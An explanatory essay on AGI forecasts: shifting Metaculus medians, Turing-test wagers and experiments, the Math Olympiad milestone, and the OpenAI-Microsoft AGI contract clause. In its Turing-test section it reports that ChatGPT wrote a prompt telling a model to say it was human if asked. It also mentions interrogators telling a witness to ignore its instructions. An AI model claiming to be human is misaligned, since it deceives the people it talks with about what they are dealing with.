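At the end of 2024, the median forecast was 11 December 2026 for Metaculus' question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and 1 January 2032 for *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The table shows both medians through 2026. Gaps mean that only one of the two dates is available.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | Time left | General AI |
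|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 months | 1 January 2032 |
| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | 19 months | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | | | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | | | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 to 13 months | 8 November 2030 |
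| 6 December 2026 | | | 15 April 2030 |

Apart from a dip in September 2025, the forecast wait for weakly general AI stayed at almost exactly two years for a year and a half. It then got shorter. The question was still open at the last of these dates, when forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 23 September 2026.

The retreat may reflect growing pessimism about AI in general, but that should have moved the harder question's date later as well. That date did move 17 months later between the end of 2024 and October 2025. But between October 2025 and Metaculus' figures for June 2026, the easier question's date moved another eight months later, while the harder question's moved four months earlier. Those four months mean little, because the harder question's date had moved by seven months in less than three weeks that spring, as a March copy in Longterm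 Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* shows. Still, there is no sign of growing general pessimism in that period.

A date can also retreat when nobody becomes more pessimistic. At the end of 2024, forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 10 September 2025, 50 per cent by December 2026 and 75 per cent by October 2029. By early September 2025 nobody had settled the question, so the first 25 per cent had gone. Someone who had learned nothing else should have shared the remaining 75 per cent among the later dates in the same proportions as before. The new median would then be the date by which the old forecast had reached

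25 + 75 / 2 = 62.5 per cent

This is halfway between 50 and 75 per cent, which puts the date between December 2026 and October 2029, probably around the start of 2028. The actual median on 5 September 2025 was April 2027, so the date moved less than the passage of time alone would justify, and the forecasters may even have become more optimistic.

The same effect could explain a good part of the harder question's early shift to later dates, though the calculation is rougher because much less of its probability was on dates that had already passed. General pessimism may also have contributed in 2025, but it isn't needed to explain the figures.

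The later figures do suggest a general change of mind in the opposite direction, toward earlier dates. After June 2026, the forecast date moved almost ten months earlier on the easier question and 27 months earlier on the harder one. By 6 December, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, nearly three years earlier than in June.

Metaculus also lets users suggest and vote on factors behind a forecast, but these are little help. In October 2025, one factor listed for the easier question, with 22 votes, was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna. In February 2026, the factors listed as making general AI arrive earlier included a loss of funding for AI companies.

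### A test that nobody runs

The predicted date moves back as time passes only if the event keeps failing to happen, so something must have kept the question open. The obvious candidate is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 game that AI companies have little reason to spend time on when newer tests attract more attention. An enthusiast did test an AI on it in 2025, partly because of this question. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes how Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a computer through its screen, struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. It considers the question settled "in spirit" since 2020 and attributes the delay in closing it to the game and the requirement for a unified system.

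Forecasters have long been too optimistic about this game. The criterion refers to an earlier question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017), for which the crowd's last estimate was June 2019. A later question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (Metaculus, 2021), asks when AI will learn the game in less than half an hour. Its median estimate was October 2025 in March 2025, but moved to late January 2026 by May and later to April 2026. This is the same kind of shift to later dates, and it supports the idea that the game was pushing back the forecast for the easier question.

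But forecasters seem to have been allowing for something besides the game. In March 2025, they expected that by that October AI would be able to learn it in half an hour. The easier question on general AI allows 100 hours, yet its median date was more than a year later. The comparison is rough, because only about 60 people had answered the question about the game, compared with more than 1,500 for the general AI question, and learning to play doesn't necessarily mean exploring all 24 rooms.

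They had good reason to, because a date for several criteria together should be later than a date for any one of them. Suppose two criteria are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of being within AI's reach by some date. The chance that both are is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If there is also only a 50 per cent chance that anyone runs the tests on a system that could pass, the chance of a successful demonstration falls to

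0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

A forecaster could therefore give each ability a 50 per cent chance and still put the chance of the question resolving positively at only 12.5 per cent. In practice the abilities are correlated, since better models tend to improve at many things at once. If the two criteria were always met together, the chance of meeting both would be 50 per cent, and the doubt about testing would reduce it to 25 per cent.

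Conjunction can also move a median by years. Say each criterion has the same chance of falling in any month, as long as it is still standing, and an even chance of falling within two years. The chance that a particular one has fallen after t years is 1 − 2^(−t/2), so the median for both comes when

(1 − 2^(−t/2))² = 0.5

which gives t of about 3.5 years. Neither ability is further away than before, but the date for having both is a year and a half later.

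The unmet criterion is therefore a better explanation than general pessimism for the later forecasts on the easier question, especially after October 2025. It is harder to say how much of the delay came from a lack of ability and how much from a lack of interest, because we can learn little about a system's ability from a test its makers haven't run.

### What readers take from the headline

People who quote the dates leave out most of these details. In 2023 The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* said that a weakly general AI should be able to do everything a typical graduate can easily do. The wording of the question is almost the reverse, that a typical graduate could easily do these four things. A machine that can do all four can't necessarily do everything else a graduate can, just as a machine that can park can't necessarily drive. The article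 does mention the SAT and the Atari game, so a careful reader had some of the information needed to notice the difference.

The campaign group PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI* lists Metaculus's 50 per cent chance of weak AGI by 2027 alongside forecasts by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two leading AI researchers, whose ranges begin in 2028. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* has a table of "AGI timelines" that puts Metaculus's 50 per cent chance by 2033 next to Elon Musk's forecast of the end of 2026 and a roughly 50 per cent chance by 2030 from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Metaculus question behind the 2033 date requires an AI that can build a model car. Musk and Hassabis may not have meant anything like that, so some of the apparent disagreement could come from different definitions.

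Discussion can drift from the criteria even when a headline includes the word "weak". Under the forum post *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, one reader predicted no AGI for ten years because deep learning would fail in fields without huge datasets. That may be a reasonable argument about AI in general, but it has little bearing on whether a system can meet the weak AGI question's SAT criterion.

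Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus median was October 2025, and one trader who had read the criteria closely bet against it specifically because of the game and the "unified" condition. Nobody knows how many Metaculus forecasters have read the criteria that closely, and some may be giving a date for AGI as they understand it.

Another question on the site shows how building forecasts on labels can mislead. It asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in October 2025 the median answer was 32.8. Adding this to the median date for weak AGI gives mid-2030, about three years before the median date for general AI, supposedly the lesser achievement. This is only a rough guide, because adding medians tends to give too early a date when forecasts have long tails, and the questions had different forecasters.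 But the general AI question requires a system that can assemble a toy Ferrari, which a superintelligent program might not be able to do, so the order is less strange than it seems from the labels alone.

People also disagree about whether the harder question is too hard or too easy. The software designer Andy Matuschak thinks its criteria describe a weak superintelligence, which is understandable, since few people, if any, could average 90 per cent across law, medicine, physics and the other subjects in MMLU. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76 per cent chance that the system which settles the question won't deserve to be called AGI, though this figure reflects the opinions of only seven traders. The concern is that a model unable to develop new abilities for itself could pass. Both criticisms can be right, because the question can demand more knowledge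 than any person has and still leave out the ability to learn a new job.

### Whether a flawed question can still be useful

A good defence of these questions is that they can show how opinions change without a perfect definition. The Decoder reported that the forecast date for the easier question had moved from 2050 in early 2020 to 2042 about a year before the article, and then to January 2026. A definition that was too easy or too hard throughout could not have produced this 24-year change, so forecasters had plainly changed their minds about how soon machines would do what the question describes.

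The defence depends on the question staying the same, but both of these questions changed slightly. Metaculus dropped the limit on SAT papers from one question and the minimum score in each subject from the other. Both changes made the criteria easier to meet, so they could have brought a forecast date forward but can't explain why one moved later. They were probably too small to change the medians much.

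What a question measures can also change while its wording stays the same. In 2020, the question on weakly general AI required four things that no single system could do, so the forecast reflected fairly broad expectations about AI. By 2026, much of the uncertainty concerned an old video game, the meaning of "unified" and whether anyone would ask for a ruling, so a change of a few months in the forecast was little evidence of when AGI would arrive. The sharp move in the second half of 2026 is more informative because the forecast for the harder question moved further in the same direction.

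Metaculus could ask separately for the date when each criterion will be met, the date when one system will be able to meet them all, and the chance that somebody will demonstrate such a system within a year of its becoming possible. In February 2026, readers would then have seen that AI had arguably met three criteria but not the fourth, and they would have been less likely to read a single date as a forecast about human-like machines. Metaculus could also run the remaining test itself whenever a promising model appeared. Replacing the game with a more modern test would be simpler, but the old and new dates would not be comparable, so the question would lose much of its value as a record of changing opinion.

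## Wagers on the Turing test that are hard to settle

The question on weakly general AI took one of its criteria from the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that last ran in 2019. Other forecasting questions and bets also depend on a Turing test, but in several cases nobody is required to hold the test.

Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell them apart. Turing didn't specify who should judge or what "reliably" meant. He did predict that with the machines of around the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. People often treat this prediction as the rule for passing, though *Who are you?* (2026) notes that Turing didn't intend it as a pass mark.

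### A contest that ended

The traditional Loebner final had four judges, four chatbots and four people. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, each judge questioned one chatbot and one person at a time, in 25-minute rounds. A program that fooled half the judges would win a silver medal, but none ever did.

A single final is a rough measurement. If a program imitated people perfectly, every judge would have to guess, and the chance of fooling at least two of the four would be

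1 − (1 + 4) / 16 = 0.69

A perfect imitation would therefore fail to win the medal about 30% of the time. A program with only a 25% chance of fooling each judge would still win it about 25% of the time.

In 2019 the organisers of the Loebner Prize dropped the human contestants and let the public chat with programs that everyone knew were programs, and the contest then ended. In 2021 a Metaculus user posted *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, a question about the date of the first such medal. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, before Metaculus closed the question after a month and resolved it as "Ambiguous".

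A more popular question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, attracted 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60 per cent. In December 2024, five years after the last contest, it was closed to new forecasts but had not been settled. In another Metaculus question, *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), forecasters gave a median of 1.3 years for AGI to follow. That interval cannot be measured until someone decides when a machine passed the silver test.

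### Ambiguous, annulled or "No"

Metaculus has two ways to close a question without an answer. "Ambiguous" means the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict. "Annulled" means the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them, often because it assumed something that turned out to be false. A resolution of "No", by contrast, means the event did not happen under the question's rules.

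The difference matters to forecasters because only "Yes" and "No" earn a score. If someone gives probability p to the outcome that occurs and never changes the forecast, Metaculus's baseline score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

The table shows the results for a forecaster who gave the silver test 60 per cent throughout.

| Resolution | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | A machine passed | +26 |
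| No | No machine passed in time | −32 |
| Ambiguous | Nobody can establish what happened | None |
| Annulled | The rules don't fit what happened | None |

Metaculus introduced annulment only in April 2023. The question about the silver medal would probably be annulled today, because the contest had clearly ended. Metaculus argues that leaving such questions unscored is fair, because two people can read the same rules carefully and understand them differently, and neither should be penalized for it. However, nobody then learns whose forecast was better.

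Some forecasting questions apply only if the test is held. Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) concerned the result "if such a test is conducted" by April 2023. Metaculus annulled the question, as would be expected if nobody held the test. The 162 forecasters lost nothing, but their 55 per cent was the chance that plant-based meat would pass if tested, not the chance that anyone would organise a test.

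### Short tests and longer ones

While these questions remained unresolved, researchers ran their own Turing tests. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system side by side, then chose which was the human. The participants played 1,023 games, and a conversation typically had eight messages.

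Some of the AI systems had instructions to play a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time and didn't know much about the world. The others were told only that they were in a Turing test and should seem human, except for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students | Online participants | Everyone |
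|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators do no better than chance, so GPT-4.5 and Llama passed with the persona. But interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, which is odd because reversing every choice would have identified the real person at that same rate. The conversations therefore did differ, and the interrogators had the wrong idea of what a person sounds like.

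Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, complain that the participants got no bonus for being right and switched between judging and being judged. They ran their own five-minute test with a bonus, separate roles and a quiz to screen out inattentive people, and an off-the-shelf model failed it. They also describe an experiment without a time limit in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo 97 per cent of the time. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, so this result doesn't show that more time would have exposed GPT-4.5.

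*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a longer test in Finland that had the opposite result. In May 2026, 36 judges questioned another person and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish for 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, but 17 judges chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. Judges often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but they were right in only 2 of the 23 cases where they did.

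The Finnish result is weaker than it sounds because judges asked only about five questions each, despite the long sessions. The model also passed as long as the judges' accuracy was not significantly different from chance, which is easier to achieve in a small experiment. It would still have passed if 23 of the 36 judges had been right and the rest wrong.

More time may help only people who know what to look for. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) used AI systems as judges. When Google's Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude detected the imitation 40 per cent of the time after one exchange and 90 per cent after three or more. A weaker judge, Ministral, performed poorly however long the conversation lasted.

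### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules, which are far more demanding than those used in any of the recent experiments.

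A committee of three picks three judges and three human contestants. Each side has one representative on the committee, and those two choose the third member. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the people.

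These rules leave less room for argument than Turing's description, but they still have gaps. A session contains at least three trials, and the general rules don't set the number a computer has to pass. Suppose a computer imitates people so well that the judges rank the candidates at random, each calling the lowest-ranked one the machine. It would have a 56 per cent chance of passing one trial, based on a count of all the possible rankings. Over three independent trials, it would succeed 92 per cent of the time if it needed one pass, 59 per cent if it needed two, and 18 per cent if it needed all three.

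The committee can fill this gap in its detailed procedures. It may have more trouble with the definition of a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, even through "the use of an external computer". Read literally, this definition excludes almost anyone who could serve as a judge.

Kurzweil or a committee member can call for a session before 2029 if they pay for it. If no computer has passed by the end of 2029, Kapor wins. This rule prevents an ambiguous ending, so the bet is much easier to settle than the Loebner questions. It also means that Kapor could win because nobody entered a suitable machine.

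Results from other tests don't count toward the bet, which protects it from weak claims. Kurzweil rejected the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test in 2014. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

Forecasters have mostly favoured Kurzweil. In October 2025 they gave him an 85 per cent chance of winning on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. But the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, which implies little more than an even chance before 2030. The second question requires informed judges, whereas a committee chooses the judges for the bet, and different people answered the two questions. Even so, a gap of about 30 percentage points is large for two such similar tests.

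### A market that depends on someone staging the test

Manifold's market *AGI When?* uses a similar test to forecast when AGI will arrive. It has more than a thousand traders and supplies the date for a clock on the site's AI page. The market resolves to the year when a system is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". For details it refers to the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and to a Metaculus question that requires tests of at least two hours, but in 2026 its own criteria were "still in draft form".

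The market's expected year was 2032 in December 2025, 2038 in March 2026 and 2046 in May. AI was improving throughout, so a delay of 14 years in five months needs some other explanation. Part of the explanation is that the expected year is an average, and traders treat the last available answer, 2049, as covering every later year and "never". If all the remaining probability were on 2029, the three expected years would correspond to a 15, 45 and 85 per cent chance of the 2049 answer. The average can therefore be late even when an early year is the most likely. One trader noticed that the expected year was 2031 when the market gave a 62 per cent chance to the years up to 2029.

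Traders had also begun to doubt that the market could settle early. One who sold a stake called it "fundamentally flawed" because someone would have to bother to hold the test and someone would have to build a leading model that would pose as a person. Another thought Kurzweil should lose under the literal terms of the bet because no company would train a model to lie that well. These doubts would explain a later date, though a few large trades can also move a play-money market a long way.

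If the market is supposed to predict when general intelligence will arrive, both conditions add irrelevant difficulty. Whether someone rents the room and pays the judges depends on people's choices rather than the system's ability. The market's question is only whether a system is capable of passing, so its wording doesn't require a test, but traders have no agreed way to recognise that ability without one.

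The test itself creates a difficulty by requiring programs to pose as human. Steve Worswick, who built the chatbot that won the last traditional Loebner contest, gave the example of a question about Norway's population. Most people wouldn't know the answer, so a program that does should hide it. The experiment by Jones and Bergen supports this point. GPT-4.5 did twice as well when instructed to act as a teenager with little general knowledge, and interrogators were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human for not knowing something. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. *HAL* (2026) treats human-likeness as a trait in its own right, which developers can train into a model using 32 features drawn from these conversations.

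Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures human-likeness and not intelligence directly. But they argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. That is a fair defence of the result as evidence about imitation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know when a machine could do a scientist's job.

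A trader on Manifold made a better case for the test's difficulty, arguing that Turing intended it. Because the test demands more than intelligence, nobody could reasonably deny that a machine that passes is intelligent. This argument works for a long test with good judges. Such a test is useful as proof of intelligence but a poor way to date its arrival, since a machine could be generally intelligent for years before anyone taught it to imitate people's typing errors.

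The traders probably overestimated one obstacle, because a company need not build a special model to deceive people in an ordinary test. Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT for a prompt that would help a model pass as human, and it wrote one telling the model to say it was human if anyone asked. A two-hour test with experts would be harder, because Jones and Bergen found that interrogators did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions.

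### Why the Mathematical Olympiad was easier to judge

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary school pupils, produced a much clearer milestone than the Turing test. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of its six problems, enough for a gold medal. The contest takes place whether or not an AI enters, its problems are new, and graders award points for proofs. A machine doesn't have to pass as human, and companies are glad to publicise a win.

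Even so, people found plenty to argue about. In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Either of them could settle Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* by acknowledging that an AI had succeeded.

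By early 2025, traders were disputing whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems. Some thought it could if it had never seen them. Others pointed out that the original bet required an AI built before the contest, since a later one might have the answers in its training data. Christiano ended the argument by saying that only the 2025 contest now mattered. Yudkowsky had earlier objected to a related challenge's rule that the AI had to be open source before the contest, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" unrelated to ability.

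A condition of this kind can easily change a forecast date. In October 2025, three months after the gold-medal results, the median forecast on a separate Metaculus question was still July 2026, a year after those results, because the question required gold by a "publicly-available LLM".

The Olympiad is clear but covers only one subject, so it leaves out most of what a test of general intelligence should measure. It is a good model for how to run an AGI test, but such a test would need to cover much more.

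### Better rules for settling a question

Questions about AI can often be settled. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 clear resolutions among 111 questions by June 2023, when some of the others weren't due yet. Forecasting sites can appoint judges in advance for questions that are difficult to settle. Metaculus has "Resolution Councils" for its most important questions, with replacements for members who become unavailable.

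Naming a single judge can be enough to settle a wager on the Turing test. Manifold's market *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* was to resolve according to the verdict of Rob Toews, who had made the prediction in *Forbes*, whether or not others agreed. It resolved to "No" on 15 December 2025. That answer fits the evidence in *Human or Machine?* (2026), where listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 38 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people.

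Relying on one person to settle a wager is risky, however. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, leaving the remaining traders to work out how to settle the market. One proposal was to copy the outcome of the larger AGI market, but that market's own rules were unfinished. A standing panel is safer, but it still needs money to run the test if the evidence is missing.

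Asking several parallel questions would help here too, as it would for weakly general AI. Forecasters could predict when an AI will fool ordinary people for five minutes, when one will fool experts for two hours, and whether anyone will hold the two-hour test by a given year. Each question would probably attract fewer forecasters, though, and a forecast from only five people isn't much of a consensus.

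The cheapest remedy is a dated fallback rule, but its wording affects the forecast. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a machine able to pass will exist by the deadline and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that someone will hold the test. If the question resolves to "No" without a test, forecasters should answer

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

If Metaculus annuls the question instead, forecasts are scored only if the test is held, so forecasters should answer 80 per cent. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet uses the first rule, which suits a bet that has to produce a winner. Annulment is better for measuring progress in AI, provided that organisers are not more likely to hold the test when they expect a machine to pass.

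The Loebner medal question could have included a rule that, if the contest ended, a panel would choose the closest surviving test within six months, and Metaculus would annul the question if there was none. Metaculus already tries to find an equivalent when a source disappears, but it is much easier to agree on what counts as equivalent before anyone knows which machine would pass.

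## The AGI clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 to 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which Microsoft would lose valuable rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. A disagreement about the wording could have led to a court case. OpenAI never used this clause, and the companies rewrote it more than once before dropping it.

| Version | Who decided | Evidence required | What Microsoft stood to lose at AGI |
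|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | A system that outperforms people at most valuable work | Any right to the AGI itself |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board | The same, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | The same, though reports conflict |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Not published | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, exclusive rights and access to research methods |
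| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

### A licence that stopped short of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. OpenAI planned to pay for its research with early products while keeping AGI itself out of a private investor's control.

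The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. The contract used a different definition, worded almost exactly like the one in OpenAI's Charter. A system could meet it by doing most paid work, without being a world expert at anything. The definition became public in 2026 through an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes it.

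The contract also changed the Charter's "systems" to "a highly autonomous system". Taken literally, the Charter's definition would cover a collection of specialised programs that together did most of the world's work, but the contract's would not. The "unified" condition in Metaculus's easier question raises the same issue.

In 2023 VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that its six-member nonprofit board would determine when it had attained AGI, and that AGI was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". IP, or intellectual property, here means mainly the models and the methods behind them. The board would have had to decide for itself what "most" meant in OpenAI's definition of AGI.

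*OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reports that Microsoft executives objected in 2019 that the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, accepted it because the company was so far behind in AI. A June 2019 memo supports this account. According to GeekWire, Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Microsoft's board that the company was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that the clause was probably an easy concession at the time. Both sides could accept a vague condition more easily if they expected it to matter only in the distant future.

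### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested again in 2021 and 2023, for a total of $13 billion. The 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors. That maximum was about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* explains that this test supplemented the Charter's wording, and that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

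The figure came from the way OpenAI paid its investors. Each could receive profits up to a fixed limit, and the nonprofit would get whatever was left. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft's limit was $92 billion and that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors in full. Microsoft's limit was also due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. If the AGI test had followed the same increases, then after four years the threshold in billions of dollars would have been

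100 × 1.2⁴ = 207

A system could then have qualified as AGI in the first year and failed to qualify four years later, even if neither it nor the people it was competing with had changed. It isn't publicly known whether the threshold was meant to rise, but the calculation shows that the number measured what OpenAI owed to investors.

A profit test is precise, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence because profits also depend on prices, costs and competition. Suppose OpenAI earns $60 billion a year from a system and spends $40 billion. It makes $20 billion a year and reaches $100 billion in five years. If a rival's cheaper product forces it to cut prices by a quarter, and it keeps the same customers, revenue falls to $45 billion and profit to $5 billion. OpenAI then needs 20 years, although the system's abilities have not changed. Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI met the test, and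 its own share of OpenAI's revenue, about 20 per cent according to Reuters, delayed that by reducing OpenAI's profits.

On its own, the profit test would also count systems that are not general as AGI. Software that only matched adverts to readers might earn $100 billion. The Charter's wording would have excluded such software, so adding the profit test introduced, in measurement terms, an irrelevant difficulty that could only delay the point at which a system counted as AGI.

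The test was also less precise than its round number made it look, because the reported wording was "ability to generate". OpenAI's accounts could show whether it had already earned the profits. But if a system only had to be capable of earning them, someone would have to estimate its future sales, and honest estimates could differ by tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI might then have claimed AGI before making any profit.

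The best defence of the profit test is that it suited its purpose, which is how a test must be judged on Messick and Kane's account. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and did not want to lose its rights before the investment had a chance to pay off. A rule that protects investors until they can collect what they are owed is reasonable, but the companies could have written one without mentioning AGI.

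Reports disagree about what Microsoft would have lost under the 2023 agreement. Luciano-Adams writes that Musk's lawyer described it as extending Microsoft's access to AGI, and a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Piedmont Exedra (2026), covering the same day in court, reports that Microsoft gained rights to technology after AGI only in the 2025 restructuring. According to Jin, Microsoft was still trying to secure exclusive access after AGI in June 2025. These accounts would mostly be consistent if the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft non-exclusive access, but this is a guess.

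### A panel to check the declaration

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company and needed Microsoft's consent. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*, OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't complete the change by the end of the year. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, since OpenAI alone could decide whether it had been achieved.

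In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights, including the right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud service, Azure, would last until AGI. But Microsoft would keep its access to models and products until 2032 even if AGI came sooner, so a declaration would no longer have its most damaging consequence, the loss of that access.

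Microsoft also received about 27 per cent of the restructured company, worth roughly $135 billion, and GeekWire reports that Microsoft's returns were no longer capped. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft could now pursue AGI itself, which the earlier contract had restricted. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay within a limit on the computing power used for training. The companies could measure computing power directly, but they had published no way to measure AGI.

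The panel took the final decision away from a company that would profit from declaring AGI, but it did not supply a definition. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies had not disclosed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Without agreed criteria, the decision would have depended largely on which experts were chosen. An expert who shared Hendrycks and colleagues' view would have rejected any system with no long-term memory, while one who cared only about whether a system could do paid work might have accepted it.

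The heads of the two companies also seemed to mean different things by AGI. Late in 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Nadella had said earlier that year that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 per cent. Growth that fast would be hard to miss, so AGI by Nadella's standard could hardly go unnoticed. Altman's remark had no effect on the contract, and Microsoft went on receiving its share of OpenAI's revenue.

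On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding, including a large investment from Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own terms had not changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. But the October announcement had not given a definition. The $100 billion figure had come from limits on investors' returns that no longer existed, so the profit test would have needed a new basis if it had survived. An outsider who read both statements could not tell whether AGI still meant $100 billion in profits, most economically valuable work, or something else.

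### Who gained from an early declaration

OpenAI generally gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Under the October terms, if OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, each year of delay would have been worth about $10 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI would also have had to wait longer to offer its models without restriction on other clouds.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduced this conflict but did not remove it. If OpenAI kept a dollar that it would otherwise have paid to Microsoft, and its value rose by a dollar, Microsoft's 27 per cent stake would gain 27 cents, leaving Microsoft 73 cents worse off. The sums were large even for Microsoft. Prior (2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, although a declaration would have stopped only part of that.

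The nonprofit board that would make the declaration was supposed to be independent of these interests, but it controlled a company that would benefit from declaring AGI. Microsoft, which wanted a late declaration, also had some influence over the board and advised on who should join it. In November 2023 the board fired Altman and reinstated him within days, and most of its members were then replaced. Nadella testified that he had objected to two candidates for the new board, and GeekWire reports that another person he had suggested later joined it. Nadella pointed out that OpenAI was free to ignore his advice.

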